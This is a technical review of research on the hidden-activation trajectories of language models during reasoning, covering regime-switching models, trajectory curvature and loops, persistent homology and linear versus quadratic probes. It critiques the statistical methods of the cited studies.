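The two regimes are equally common in the long run. If we don't use the point's position to infer its recent moves, the best single rule for both regimes is to predict no move. This prediction is wrong by 1 every time, so the error variance is 1.

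Someone who knows the last regime can do better. After a move of +1, the expected next move is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. This forecast is off by 0.4 with probability 0.8 and by 1.6 with probability 0.2, so the error variance is 0.8 × 0.16 + 0.2 × 2.56 = 0.64.

Now suppose we infer the regime after seeing the next point. If the point went up, the regime must have been +1, and the rule for that regime fits the move perfectly, so the error variance is 0. It would still be 0 if the regimes switched with probability 0.5, in which case knowing the last regime would be useless for forecasting.

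Assigning each move to a regime after seeing it can improve predictions even when there are no regimes. For example, if every move comes from one bell curve centred on zero, we can call the positive moves one regime and the negative moves another. Predicting each move as the average for its "regime" then removes 64% of the variance.

The honest forecast in the first example can also be made without regimes. The last move is the difference between the last two positions, so the linear rule x(t + 1) = x(t) + 0.6 [x(t) − x(t − 1)] makes exactly the same predictions. The gain from 1 to 0.64 shows that the last move helps predict the next one, but not that there is more than one rule. Neither Carson and Reisizadeh nor the later study of base and reasoning models, discussed below, reports a comparison with such a linear rule.

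It is unclear which kind of label produced the 0.68. Carson and Reisizadeh's prediction formula weights the regimes by their probabilities given the activations so far, which would be a fair forecast. But they obtain these probabilities by forward-backward inference, which passes through the trace in both directions, and their appendix defines them as probabilities given the whole trace. If they used the appendix's version, the labels depended on the activation that the model was meant to predict. Testing on held-out traces doesn't remove this problem, because the inference runs on those traces too.

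Assigning labels in hindsight reduces error less in 40 dimensions than in one. If the errors were Gaussian and spread evenly over 40 independent directions, four labels could remove at most about 7% of their variance. Going from one regime to four removed more than a third (from 0.42 to 0.26). Hindsight alone could therefore explain the gain only if the errors were concentrated in a few directions, which is common in activations, or fell into real clusters.

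In a second experiment, Carson and Reisizadeh inserted misinformation into the prompts of two language models and tracked about 3,000 traces, each around 50 sentences long, as the models accepted or rejected it. A switching model with three regimes had an R² of 0.72 for one language model and 0.69 for the other. A recurrent neural network, which builds up a memory of earlier steps, scored 0.48 and 0.46 in the paper's table (the text gives 0.57 to 0.58). Such a network can in principle learn to recognise a regime from earlier steps, so its much lower score is a further reason to suspect that the switching model also had information from the future. However, the network could just have been badly trained.

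This experiment offers the most natural case for regimes because the models' agreement with the false claims tended to be either very low or very high. But the researchers caused many of the shifts by inserting text at chosen steps.

### Comparing base and reasoning models

If regimes matter for reasoning, training a model to reason might change them. In *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026) compared four base models with their reasoning counterparts. Three of the reasoning models were distilled from R1, one built on Llama-8B and two on Qwen models with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. The fourth was QwQ-32B. They used three mathematics benchmarks and MMLU-Pro, split the traces into sentences, and took the activation at each sentence's last token.

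Instead of principal components, they compressed the activations with an encoder in the style of CEBRA, a method first used for recordings of brain activity. CEBRA is contrastive, meaning that it learns from pairs of steps that should end up close together and pairs that should end up far apart. Let z be the encoded vector of a step, z⁺ that of a neighbouring step in the same trace, and z⁻ that of a distant step or a step from another problem. Training minimises

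−log [ exp(z·z⁺/τ) / ( exp(z·z⁺/τ) + Σ exp(z·z⁻/τ) ) ],

where the sum runs over the z⁻ vectors and τ controls how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. The loss is low when a step is much more similar to its neighbour than to the other steps.

They then fitted a switching linear model to the encoded trajectories by expectation-maximization. They chose the number of regimes that minimised the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which is −2 times the log-likelihood plus the number of parameters times the logarithm of the number of observations. Adding a regime therefore lowers the BIC only if the better fit outweighs the penalty for the extra parameters.

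Their averages over the four benchmarks are below. The effective number of regimes discounts rare regimes, and persistence is the probability of staying in the same regime from one sentence to the next. The last column is the average distance between each row of the transition matrix and a row in which every regime is equally likely.

| Model pair | Effective regimes, base → reasoning | Persistence | Distance from uniform |
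|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 4.60 → 4.65 | 0.70 → 0.82 | 0.48 → 0.60 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 2.60 → 5.30 | 0.78 → 0.79 | 0.39 → 0.61 |
| Qwen-14B | 3.00 → 5.80 | 0.78 → 0.77 | 0.43 → 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B | 5.25 → 5.59 | 0.74 → 0.79 | 0.55 → 0.60 |

Despite the paper's title, persistence clearly rose in only two of the four pairs. Harrasse and colleagues acknowledge the mixed results and put more weight on the last column, which rose in every pair. But that column adds almost no information beyond the persistence and the number of regimes. In the example with the moving point, each row of the transition matrix is 0.8 and 0.2, so its distance from 0.5 and 0.5 is 0.3, which is the persistence minus one half. With K regimes, the distance is the persistence minus 1/K, provided no switch to another regime is more likely than 1/K. Applied to the table's averages, this formula gives all eight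 distances to within 0.02. For Qwen-14B, the distance rose because the reasoning model had more regimes.

Persistence is hard to compare between models with different numbers of regimes. Suppose we split the +1 regime into two identical copies and let the system pick between them at random at every step. The model's predictions don't change, but the probability of staying in the same labelled regime falls from 0.8 to 0.6. Harrasse and colleagues prove a general version of this. So the base Qwen models, with about three regimes, may look persistent because their regimes are broad.

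When the researchers instead fixed the number of regimes at five, the reasoning model had higher persistence than the base model in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark. But if a base model has three regimes, fitting five will tend to split some of them and artificially lower its persistence. The cleanest comparisons are Llama-8B and the 32B pair, where the base and reasoning models had similar numbers of regimes without the number being fixed. Persistence rose by 0.12 and 0.05 respectively.

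The encoder could also create persistence, since it learns to put neighbouring steps together. To check this, Harrasse and colleagues retrained it on random pairs of non-adjacent steps from the same trace. Persistence was still higher for reasoning models in all 12 combinations. When they used principal components instead of the encoder, base and reasoning models still differed, but the regimes were short-lived and more numerous. So the difference between the models seems fairly robust, but whether there are a few long-lived regimes depends partly on how the researchers compress the activations.

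The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning makes regimes persist because it rewards whole traces, and so favours sticking with a coherent strategy. That explanation doesn't fit the three distilled models, which learned by imitating traces. When they trained a Llama model on 100,000 traces from R1, the number of regimes rose early in training, but persistence fell.

Alternatively, the text may produce the regimes. A reasoning model writes differently from a base model, for example by checking its work for several sentences in a row, and its activations will reflect that. In *Reasoning as State Transition*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked how well a probe could read the correct answer from a model's final-layer activation as it wrote. The activations shifted continuously during reasoning, and the researchers used counterfactual experiments to identify the meaning of the generated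 text as the main cause. Extra computation was not enough to produce the shift, and differences between the models' parameters had little effect. A base model reading a reasoning model's trace might therefore pass through much the same regimes. Fitting regimes to the base model's activations as it reads such a trace would separate the effect of the training from the effect of the text.

### Do the regimes predict anything?

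The switching model assumes that the next regime depends only on the current one. In the example, the regime two steps later is therefore the same with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Harrasse and colleagues checked whether the observed two-step frequencies matched the square of the one-step matrix. For reasoning models, the mismatch was smaller than in randomly reordered sequences of regimes, while the results for base models were more scattered. A model with one step of memory also had a better BIC than a model with two in most runs on reasoning models. However, the regime sequences came from a procedure that assumes one step of memory, so they were likely to look as if they had it.

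In the state-swap test, Harrasse and colleagues kept the fitted rules but shuffled which regime used which rule. Predictions got much worse, so they concluded that the regimes follow distinct rules. But they infer each regime label from the whole trace, and labels inferred in hindsight would pass this test even if they were useless for forecasting. In the example, swapping the two rules raises the squared error from 0 to 4, however often the regimes switch.

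A better test is to randomly shuffle the encoded sentences within each trace and fit the model again. With the sentences in their original order, the switching model's R² was 0.035 to 0.116 higher than that of a single linear rule on GSM8K (school mathematics) and MATH-500. After shuffling, it was lower in every case, by 0.047 to 0.437. If hindsight alone had produced the advantage, it should have helped with the shuffled traces too. So at least part of the gain seems to depend on the real order of the steps, although a linear rule with a longer memory might also capture that part.

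These gains are much smaller than the 0.16 from Carson and Reisizadeh's ablation. They are also larger for the base model than for the reasoning model in all six pairs, which is surprising if training makes the regimes richer. Even the best switching models leave much of the variance unexplained. In a separate test on two benchmarks, R² was 0.24 to 0.48 for reasoning models' traces and 0.45 to 0.65 for base models' traces.

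Some evidence suggests that the regimes correspond to kinds of step. A language model labelled each sentence by its function. In the small reasoning model, one regime contained 78% of the sentences expressing uncertainty and 68% of those checking earlier work. In the 14-billion-parameter model, these two kinds of sentence mostly fell into separate regimes.

### Using the regimes to change or select traces

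Harrasse and colleagues also tried to transplant the regimes of a reasoning model into its base model. They paused generation every 20 tokens, encoded the base model's activation, and assigned it to the nearest regime of the reasoning model. This assignment uses no future information. They then looked up the most likely next regime and pushed the activation in the direction that regime's rule predicted.

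The transplant was tested on problems that the base model had failed in all eight attempts. With it, the base models solved between 22% and 60% of these problems at least once in eight new attempts, depending on the model and benchmark. The paper lists the unmodified models' score as 0 "by construction".

That baseline is too low. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 66% chance of failing all eight attempts, but a 34% chance of succeeding at least once in the next eight. With an 11% success rate, the chance of at least one success is about 60%. Some improvement would therefore have appeared without any intervention, and measuring how much would require eight fresh attempts by the unmodified model. A push of the same size in a random direction would be another useful control. It is unclear how much of the reasoning model's strategy the method transfers. When regimes persist with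 probability 0.8, the most likely next regime is the current one, so most of the pushes would tend to keep the model in its current regime.

The second application, PrefixGuard, uses regimes to decide which trace to continue. It starts four traces and stops each after a quarter of the token budget. A fixed formula scores them, partly by how much time they spent in regimes that often led to wrong answers. PrefixGuard then finishes the highest-scoring trace, generates some new ones, and picks an answer from the results.

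In 11 of 12 settings, PrefixGuard was more accurate than self-consistency, which samples several complete traces and takes the most common answer. The average gain over all 12 settings was 4.5 percentage points. The largest gain was 12.5 points, for Qwen-14B on a set of simple word problems, but self-consistency's score there had a standard deviation of 21.7 points. Each setting had only 18 to 50 problems.

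The objection about future information is weak here, because PrefixGuard has to score a trace before it is complete. The regimes may still not be what helps, since PrefixGuard also learned from examples of right and wrong answers, which self-consistency doesn't use. A simple classifier trained on the same activations and outcomes, without regimes, would be a fairer comparison.

### Clusters and transition matrices

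One can study transitions without modelling how the activations move. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, sorted steps into clusters and counted how often a step in one cluster followed a step in another. Dividing each count by its row total gives a transition matrix. They did this for three small models on mathematics, factual and common-sense questions.

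Let X(t) be the matrix of token activations in step t, reduced to 128 dimensions. Yu and colleagues kept a running total,

G(t) = G(t − 1) + X(t)ᵀX(t),

and represented the step by the 64 largest eigenvalues of G(t). Each eigenvalue measures how much activation has accumulated along one of the main directions. K-means, which groups points around a chosen number of centres, then sorted the steps into five clusters.

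The researchers tested the transition matrix by using it to generate artificial sequences and comparing each cluster's average position in these sequences with its position in the real traces. The order of the five clusters matched perfectly in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset, which they took as evidence that the clusters capture the natural order of reasoning.

The running total makes this result much less informative. Adding XᵀX can never lower an eigenvalue, so the numbers representing each step never decrease through the trace. If every step added the same matrix, the eigenvalues at step 6 would be exactly six times those at step 1. Clustering these numbers will therefore tend to separate early steps from late ones, even if all the steps do the same thing. The names Yu and colleagues gave the clusters also raise doubts. For Llama on social common-sense questions, "option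 analysis" came first on average and "scenario description" fourth, which is a strange order for solving a problem.

*How Hard Does It Think?* (2026) uses the same kind of clusters, also computed from cumulative totals, so it has the same weakness. *PRISM* (2026) avoids it by having a language model sort steps into four categories based on their text. It also allows the next category to depend on several previous ones, but this increases the size of the transition matrix from 4 rows with one previous category to 64 with three.

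### Several rules or one curved rule

Carson and Reisizadeh's 40 dimensions hold only about half of the variance, and leaving out dimensions can make linear dynamics appear to have separate regimes. For example, a point moving round a circle at a steady speed has linear dynamics, because one rotation matrix describes its movement exactly. But if only its height is recorded, the same height sometimes precedes a rise and sometimes a fall. A model with a "rising" regime and a "falling" regime would fit the heights well, and both regimes would persist. Their single rule did no better in the full space (0.51) than in 40 dimensions (0.58), which is some evidence that the missing dimensions don't explain the regimes. The comparison is inconclusive, though, because a rule for thousands of dimensions is harder to estimate.

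Carson and Reisizadeh also removed transitions in which the activation changed very little, because they considered these jitter. Removing the small moves from a single bell curve leaves two separate humps, which a clustering method could easily misclassify as two regimes. The effect should be weaker in many dimensions, where the same filter leaves a hollow shell, and weaker still because they clustered the errors of the linear rule instead of the moves. Still, the filter biases the result towards their conclusion, and repeating the analysis without it would be a simple check.

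Extra parameters are less of a concern. The rules for four regimes in 40 dimensions have 6,560 parameters, compared with 1,640 for one regime, but the data contain 1.6 million coordinates to predict. Carson and Reisizadeh also measured the gain on traces they hadn't used for fitting, where memorising noise doesn't improve a model's predictions.

Even a genuine gain would not show what kind of non-linearity is present. A switching model is linear in pieces, and enough pieces can approximate any smooth curve. On the interval from 0 to 1, the best straight line explains 93.75% of the variance in x². Two lines, one for each half, explain 99.6%, and four explain 99.98%. The fit improves with each added line even though x² has no regimes. With enough data, BIC would also be better for several pieces than for one, so a better BIC for several regimes is not evidence that the regimes are discrete.

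A clear jump between regimes would be better evidence of discreteness. Gupta and Kumar, in *Reasoning Phases Are Continuous, Not Discrete*, looked for such jumps in 997 mathematics traces from the distilled Llama-8B model, using switching linear models and a separate analysis of phase boundaries. The activations shifted only slightly at the boundaries. Along the second principal component, the shift was about 0.29 standard deviations, and two bell curves that far apart overlap by about 88%. Harrasse and colleagues found well-separated clusters in many traces from the same model, but they used later layers and an encoder trained to place neighbouring steps close together. Fitting both analyses to the same layer, with and without the encoder, would show whether the separation was already in the activations.

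## Turns and loops in the path of activations

A switching model describes a trajectory by its rules for moving from one step to the next. Researchers have also measured a trajectory's shape directly, without labels or fitted rules, including how sharply it turns and whether it returns to a region it has left. But even a path through random points has turns and loops, so these measurements mean little without a comparison to what chance would produce.

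### Position, velocity and curvature

The position of a trajectory at step t is the activation h(t). Its velocity is the difference between successive activations, v(t) = h(t + 1) − h(t). Menger curvature measures how sharply the path turns over three successive points. If the points form a triangle with area Δ and sides a, b and c, their curvature is

κ = 4Δ / (abc).

This equals 1 divided by the radius of the circle through the three points, so a tight turn has a high curvature.

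A path through the points (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1) goes one unit right and then one unit up. The three points form a triangle with area 0.5 and sides 1, 1 and √2, so the curvature is 4 × 0.5 / √2, or about 1.41. The two velocities are at right angles, so the cosine of the angle between them is 0.

Curvature depends on distance as well as angle, so doubling all the coordinates would halve it to 0.71. It is zero for any three points on a line, whether the path continues from (1,0) to (2,0) or reverses to (0.5,0). The cosine between the velocities distinguishes these cases, since it is 1 when the path continues and −1 when it reverses.

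### Logical form and subject matter

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Reasoning*, used these measures to test whether a path depends on the logic of an argument or its subject. They had GPT-5 write 30 abstract arguments of 8 to 16 steps, then rewrite each one for 20 topics and in four languages. One argument includes the steps "if A then B", "if B then C", and later "A", from which B and C follow. In the weather version, converging moisture produces thunderclouds and then heavy rain, while in the finance version, a company's healthy interest coverage gets it a bank loan.

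The researchers ran the texts through six models and averaged the final-layer activations over each step. They compared positions and velocities by cosine similarity, and curvature sequences by correlation. The results for a small Qwen model are typical.

| Measure | Same logic | Same topic | Same language | Same logic, steps shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.30 |
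| Velocity | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Curvature | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

Position mostly follows the language, and topic matters only slightly more than logic. Velocity follows logic more than topic or language, but only weakly. Curvature shows this pattern much more clearly, with a correlation of 0.46 to 0.58 between texts with the same logic across the six models.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that logic controls the velocity of the path, and that models have learned logical structure beyond surface form. However, versions of the same abstract argument also share much of their surface form. Their conditionals, facts and conclusions are in the same places, and many conclusions cite the same step numbers, as in "From [1] and [5], thunderclouds develop". A long conditional probably has a different average activation from a short statement of fact, whatever the topic, so the paths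 could bend at the same places even if the logic had no effect on them.

Shuffling the steps doesn't separate these explanations, because it moves the sentence forms along with the logic. A more informative test would keep the form of every sentence but make the conclusions invalid ("From [1] and [5], the river freezes"). If the curvatures still matched, they would reflect the form. The models were also given finished arguments, and the path may bend differently when a model generates its own.

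### Zigzags from token to token

*The Geometry of Thought* (Anderson, 2026) follows the path from token to token instead of from step to step. It uses more than 25,000 reasoning traces on law, science, code and mathematics from two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The average cosine between successive velocities was about −0.4 in all eight combinations of model and subject. Anderson interprets this as a universal oscillation caused by attention and the feed-forward network pulling in opposing directions.

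Unrelated points would give nearly the same number. The activation h(t + 1) is added in one velocity and subtracted in the next. If the points are independent and have variance σ², the dot product of successive velocities averages −σ², while each velocity has an average squared length of 2σ². The cosine is then about −0.5.

If neighbouring points instead have a correlation of ρ, and points two apart have a correlation of ρ², the cosine is about −(1 − ρ)/2, which is −0.4 when ρ is 0.2. A slight resemblance between each activation and the one before is therefore enough to produce the measured value. The proposed cause doesn't fit well either, because attention and the feed-forward network alternate from layer to layer, while this measure compares tokens at a single layer.

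Anderson's main claim is that a larger model changes the geometry of reasoning in some subjects but not others. Between the smaller and the larger model, the number of principal components needed to account for 95% of the variance fell from 501 to 274 in law and from 115 to 92 in code. It barely changed in science (237 and 235) and stayed at 501 in mathematics. The code problems also formed more distinct clusters in the larger model, which Anderson takes as a sign of separate programming strategies.

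But both measures use the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning, so they describe how the model represents the questions. The number of components also can't exceed the number of questions minus one, and the code dataset had only 164 questions.

The repeated 501 is also suspicious. Anderson divides this number by the same measure for a single trace, and the published ratios imply that the single-trace number was 51 in four of the eight conditions. A program that computes at most 500 components could return 501 when it never reaches 95%, and one that computes at most 50 could return 51. If that happened here, 501 means "more than 500", and the mathematics result could have changed a lot without the reported number showing it.

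A third measure does use the reasoning, but only its endpoints. It compares the direction from the first activation to the last across traces. For law, the similarity rose from 0.72 in the smaller model to 0.94 in the larger one. Generation stopped after 512 tokens, so some traces may have ended on an answer and others in the middle of a sentence. If the larger model finished more often, that alone would tend to make its traces end in similar places.

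Anderson also trained a network to predict the last activation from the first two. A decoder recovered the correct answer from the predicted activation in 63.6% of held-out legal tasks, ten percentage points better than the baselines. This experiment used the smaller model, so it is not evidence that the larger model's more compact geometry makes the outcome easier to predict.

### Paths without text

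Some models reason in hidden vectors instead of words. COCONUT feeds its last hidden activation back in as the next input, rather than a token. CODI also reasons in vectors, but learns to do so from its own written reasoning. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues, 2026) studied small GPT-2-based versions of both on 8,792 school mathematics problems. Each model took six hidden steps per problem, so trace length can't explain any differences between the models.

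The researchers measured the length of each move, the cosine between successive velocities, and the logarithm of the ratio of each move's length to the previous one's. For CODI, the logarithm was always negative, meaning that each move was shorter than the one before. For COCONUT, it had a sharp positive spike at the third step. They concluded that CODI is stable and converges, while COCONUT is unstable and explores several lines of reasoning.

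Instability means that nearby paths separate, and moves can get longer without that happening. Suppose a point moves by 1, then 2, then 4, wherever it starts. The logarithm of the ratio between successive moves is ln 2 each time, or about 0.69, but two points that start close together stay exactly the same distance apart. COCONUT's spike may also simply reflect its unusually short move from the second vector to the third, since the next ratio divides by the length of that move.

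Duraipandian and colleagues tested stability more directly by adding noise to the inputs. COCONUT's paths shifted more than CODI's relative to the size of the vectors, but the researchers attribute this to COCONUT's smaller vectors. At the two lower noise levels, paths leading to wrong answers shifted more than paths leading to right ones. The paper's discussion links correct answers in CODI to shorter paths, but its appendix reports slightly longer paths for correct answers in both models.

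### Cycles in a graph of clusters

*Topology of Reasoning* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) studies loops by turning each trajectory into a graph. It splits each trace into steps at line breaks, averages the activations over each step, and uses k-means to sort the steps from all the problems in a dataset into 200 clusters. Each cluster is a node. For each trace, an arrow runs from every step's cluster to the next step's cluster, and its length is the distance between the cluster centres.

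The nine steps of the 1-to-30 example might give this path:

plan → count → count → calculate → doubt → count → calculate → check → answer

A **cycle** occurs when the path returns to a cluster after leaving it, as it does here for "count" and "calculate". Each cluster is a kind of step, so the path can return to one without backtracking. Step 6, for example, returns to the "count" cluster to count the multiples of 6 for the first time. The dependency graph of the same trace has no cycles because its nodes are individual steps.

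The **diameter** is the greatest distance between any two clusters, measured along the shortest route and ignoring pairs with no route between them. If every arrow in the example had length 1, the diameter would be 4, the distance from "plan" to "answer".

The **small-world index** compares the graph with a random one:

S = (C / C_rand) / (L / L_rand).

C is the clustering coefficient, the average share of pairs of a node's neighbours that are linked to each other, and L is the average length of the shortest route between two nodes. For a random graph with N nodes and an average of k neighbours per node, C_rand is k/(N − 1) and L_rand is ln N / ln k. With arrows of length 1, the example has C = 0.42 and L = 2.11, compared with 0.40 and 2.58 for a random graph, so S is about 1.28. A high S means that the graph has tight local groups but short routes overall.

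Minegishi and colleagues compared a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 with its base model on three sets of mathematics problems. More of the reasoning model's traces contained cycles, and its average cycle count was about five. The cycle count is the largest number of returns to any one cluster. The reasoning model's graphs also had larger diameters and a small-world index about six times as high. Cycles were more common on harder problems.

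### How many loops chance would produce

Reasoning models also write longer traces, and longer paths revisit more clusters by chance. If each step moved at random to one of the other 199 clusters, a trace of 10 steps would have a 17% chance of containing a cycle, and a trace of 50 steps would have a chance of more than 99%. With 50 clusters instead of 200, the chance for 10 steps would be 54%.

Real traces should have even more repeats than this, because one problem uses only a few of the clusters. A trace of 50 steps that stays within ten clusters visits each one five times on average, so even the reasoning model's count of about five is not surprising for a long trace.

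Minegishi and colleagues found that the reasoning model had more traces with cycles whether they used 50, 100 or 200 clusters, so the choice of 200 doesn't explain the difference between the models. But they didn't control for the length of the traces, which they could have done by counting cycles in only the first 20 steps of each. The code sketch in their appendix also treats two successive steps in the same cluster as a cycle, although their definition excludes this. Unless they removed such repeats beforehand, two sums in a row would count as a cycle.

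The small-world result partly repeats the earlier finding, because a path that never revisits a cluster has no triangles, so its clustering coefficient and its index are both zero. In the example, "count", "calculate" and "doubt" form a triangle only because the path returns to "count". The index also mixes units, because L uses distances between activations while L_rand counts links. Multiplying every activation by ten would divide the index by ten without changing the pattern of links.

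Diameter has a similar problem. It grew in later layers, which the paper interprets as broader exploration. But activations usually get larger with depth because each layer adds to a running sum, so the distances between them grow too. Dividing the diameter by the average size of the activations would help separate the two effects.

More cycles also don't always go with better reasoning. On problems from a hard competition, every trace by the 14-billion-parameter model had a cycle, but the 32-billion model had fewer traces with cycles and was more accurate. Minegishi and colleagues attribute this to the smaller model's tendency to switch between languages.

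They also fine-tuned a model on each of two versions of a 1,000-example set. The better version gave larger diameters and higher accuracy (56.7% against 50.0% on AIME 2024). But when they passed examples from two training sets through one unmodified model, the diameters and cycle counts also differed between the sets. The text can therefore change these measures without any change in the model.

### Loops that ignore the order of steps

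Persistent homology can detect loops without sorting steps into clusters. It treats each step as a point and links any two points that are closer than some distance, then gradually increases that distance. Each point starts as its own group. As links appear, groups merge, and rings of points may form and later fill in. The method records the distances at which each group or ring appears and disappears. A ring that lasts over a wide range of distances is less likely to be an accident of spacing.

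The four corners of a square with sides of length 1 form a ring at distance 1, when the sides link them. At distance 1.41, the diagonals link opposite corners and fill in the ring, so it lasts for 0.41. This result doesn't depend on the order in which a path visits the corners or on whether the path returns to its starting point. A ring in the cloud of activations is therefore not evidence that the reasoning went back to an earlier idea.

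In *The Shape of Reasoning*, Tan, Lee and colleagues (2025) applied this method to traces by eight models on 180 competition problems. They used sentence embeddings, vectors that a separate model produces to represent the meaning of a text, so their results describe the written trace, not the reasoning model's activations. They scored the quality of each trace by aligning it with an expert's solution and averaging the similarity of the matched steps.

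They then predicted this score from 28 topological features, or from six graph features based on those of Minegishi and colleagues. The average R² was 0.236 for the topological features and 0.064 for the graph features. But with only 180 traces per model, 28 random features would give an R² of roughly 0.15, and six would give roughly 0.03. Adjusting for the number of features lowered the averages to 0.112 and 0.032, and the topological features predicted the score better for seven of the eight models.

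The graph features were also at a disadvantage. Tan and colleagues clustered each trace separately, using 200 clusters, or one per step if the trace was shorter. In a trace of up to 200 steps, nearly every step has its own cluster, and loops appear only if sentences repeat. In a longer trace, at least two steps must share a cluster, which their code counts as a loop. Their loop feature therefore mostly indicates whether a trace has more than 200 steps.

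The topological features also include the number of steps. An analysis of all eight models partly controls for this by entering the features in 18 groups. The group containing the number of steps had no clear effect, while three others did. Together, the 18 groups explained only about 7% of the variance in quality. The same embeddings produced both the features and the quality score, so a quirk of the embedding model could create a relationship between them.

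Tan and colleagues suggest that good traces keep to a coherent main line of reasoning and make short, varied checks. But they warn that a different embedding model, splitting rule or distance measure can create or remove loops without any change in the argument.

### Shapes created by a projection

Plotting a trajectory reduces hundreds or thousands of dimensions to two or three, which can create shapes that aren't in the data. A path up a spiral staircase looks like a circle from above, although it never returns to the same place. Even a long random walk in many dimensions traces a smooth arch when plotted on its first two principal components, because its position follows half a cosine wave along one component and a full wave along the other.

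Zhou and colleagues illustrate their idea of reasoning as a smooth flow with plots of this kind. Any finite set of points lies on some smooth curve, and they acknowledge that smoothness can't be rigorously tested on text, which is discrete. Their similarity figures don't have this problem because they are calculated from the full activations. Minegishi and colleagues likewise use flattened pictures only as illustrations and calculate cycles and diameters from clusters in the full space.

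Duraipandian and colleagues also calculate their numerical measures in the full space, but they base some of their claims about strategy on plots. In two dimensions, CODI's vectors form two tight groups, while COCONUT's spread outward in a butterfly shape. They infer that CODI settles between two modes, whereas COCONUT keeps several lines of reasoning open. They also analyse a version of CODI that other researchers trained with extra supervision tying each vector to a written step. Its vectors form even tighter groups in two dimensions, but the same projection method in three dimensions shows them spreading outward from the centre, much like COCONUT's.

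## What linear probes show about reasoning and what they miss

Measures of shape treat an activation as a point on a path and don't measure the information it contains. Linear probes test for that information, but they can't detect some very simple properties, even when the activation contains everything needed to compute them.

### A property that no weighted sum can read

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question, checks its answer by another method, and keeps both results in its activation. One coordinate of the activation, x, is +1 if the first result is yes and −1 if it is no. Another coordinate, y, represents the result of the check in the same way. We want a probe that detects whether the two results agree.

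| First result, x | Check result, y | Do they agree? | Product, xy |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | yes | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | yes | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | no | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | no | −1 |

A linear probe computes w₁x + w₂y + b and answers "agree" when the score is positive. The scores in the first two rows add up to 2b, so b has to be positive. The scores in the last two rows also add up to 2b, but they require b to be negative, so no choice of weights works. A linear probe can't compute disagreement (exclusive-or) either, for the same reason.

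If we add the product xy as a third coordinate, a linear probe can predict agreement perfectly with a weight of 1 on the product and 0 on everything else. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, tested this by mixing two such coordinates into a 64-dimensional space. A linear probe had an accuracy of 0.501, and a probe that could use products had 1.000. A flat boundary can get three of the four rows right, but the usual fitting methods set both weights close to zero because neither coordinate alone is correlated with agreement.

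A model can also do the multiplication itself and store the answer along a separate direction, where a linear probe can read it. According to *Compressed Computation* (2025), Marks observed that directions for exclusive-or are common in real models, and argued that they could mislead probes. Suppose we train a probe to detect a first result of "yes", but the check was also "yes" in all our examples. The probe could then learn either "the first result is yes" or "the results agree", because both labels match in every example. The labels are opposite when the check is "no". In the toy model of *Compressed Computation*, reading an exclusive-or took weights about 2.4 times as large overall as reading a single input. Researchers usually penalise large weights when they train probes, so most probes should favour the first result over agreement.

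### Probes that can multiply

A quadratic probe adds the products of all pairs of entries to the weighted sum. For an activation with 1,536 entries, it has about 1.18 million coefficients, compared with 1,537 for a linear probe, so it easily overfits. Lee and Kondor prefer a restricted version that multiplies just two weighted sums,

f(h) = (u · h + a)(v · h + b) + w · h + c,

which has about 4,600 coefficients. It can read agreement if u picks out x and v picks out y.

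Lee and Kondor also give a reason for using polynomials in particular. Two models can produce identical outputs while storing their activations in different coordinates. Lee and Kondor prove that, under some technical conditions, the coordinates at the final layer can differ only by an invertible matrix and a shift. A type of probe that can read a property in one model should be able to read it in the other. Among probes that are weighted sums of a fixed, finite set of functions, only the polynomials up to a given degree have this guarantee, and linear probes are the degree-one case. The proof covers only the final layer, but researchers often probe the middle ones.

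Their main test on real models was whether a subject and verb agree, meaning that both are singular or both are plural. This has the same structure as the agreement of x and y. They trained 30 linear probes on each of the two words and predicted agreement from the 60 scores. In a model with 410 million parameters, the AUROC was 0.755 for a weighted sum of the scores, 0.872 for a full quadratic and 0.955 for the restricted quadratic. (AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) The full quadratic was almost perfect on its training data, which suggests it overfit.

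The probe receives information about the subject from one token and about the verb from another, and compares them itself. It would work just as well if the model never compared them, so its success doesn't show that the model encodes agreement. The same is true of x and y. If "non-linearly encoded" only requires that the activation contain the information, then any activation that holds two results also encodes their agreement, which is a very weak claim about the model.

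This weakness affects a common test for non-linear encoding. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) compared the accuracy of a linear probe and a small neural network trained on the same activations. If the network is more accurate, a weighted sum of the activations is not enough to recover the information, but the comparison doesn't show whether the model or the network did the extra computation. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) likewise warns that complex probes are more likely to pick up signals that the model doesn't use.

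Comparing the probe with one trained on random labels doesn't remove the problem. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains that this control is meant to expose probes that score well just by memorising words. But the restricted quadratic probe could do badly on random labels and still be computing agreement on its own.

### Separability over the course of a trace

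Another approach measures how well activations separate without training a probe. Chun, Polo and Chung (2026), in *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave a small reasoning model, Ministral 3 8B, nested logical expressions such as "(True and False) or (True xor True)". Each operation is a node in a tree, and the largest trees had 31 nodes. The model worked through the nodes in a fixed order, writing a header, the logic and the result for each. It got every node right in 98% of traces. When it had to answer immediately, its final answer was right 59% of the time, barely better than guessing.

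For a given node, Chun and colleagues took the activations of 256 traces at the same point in the format and grouped them by whether the node's correct value was true or false. They then calculated how many dimensions a random projection of the activations has to keep for a flat boundary to separate the two groups. If that number is N*, the capacity is

α = 2 / N*.

Groups that are further apart or more compact need fewer dimensions and so have a higher capacity. If the node's value were unrelated to the activations, N* would be about 128, half the number of traces, and the capacity would be about 0.016. If ten dimensions were enough, the capacity would be 0.2.

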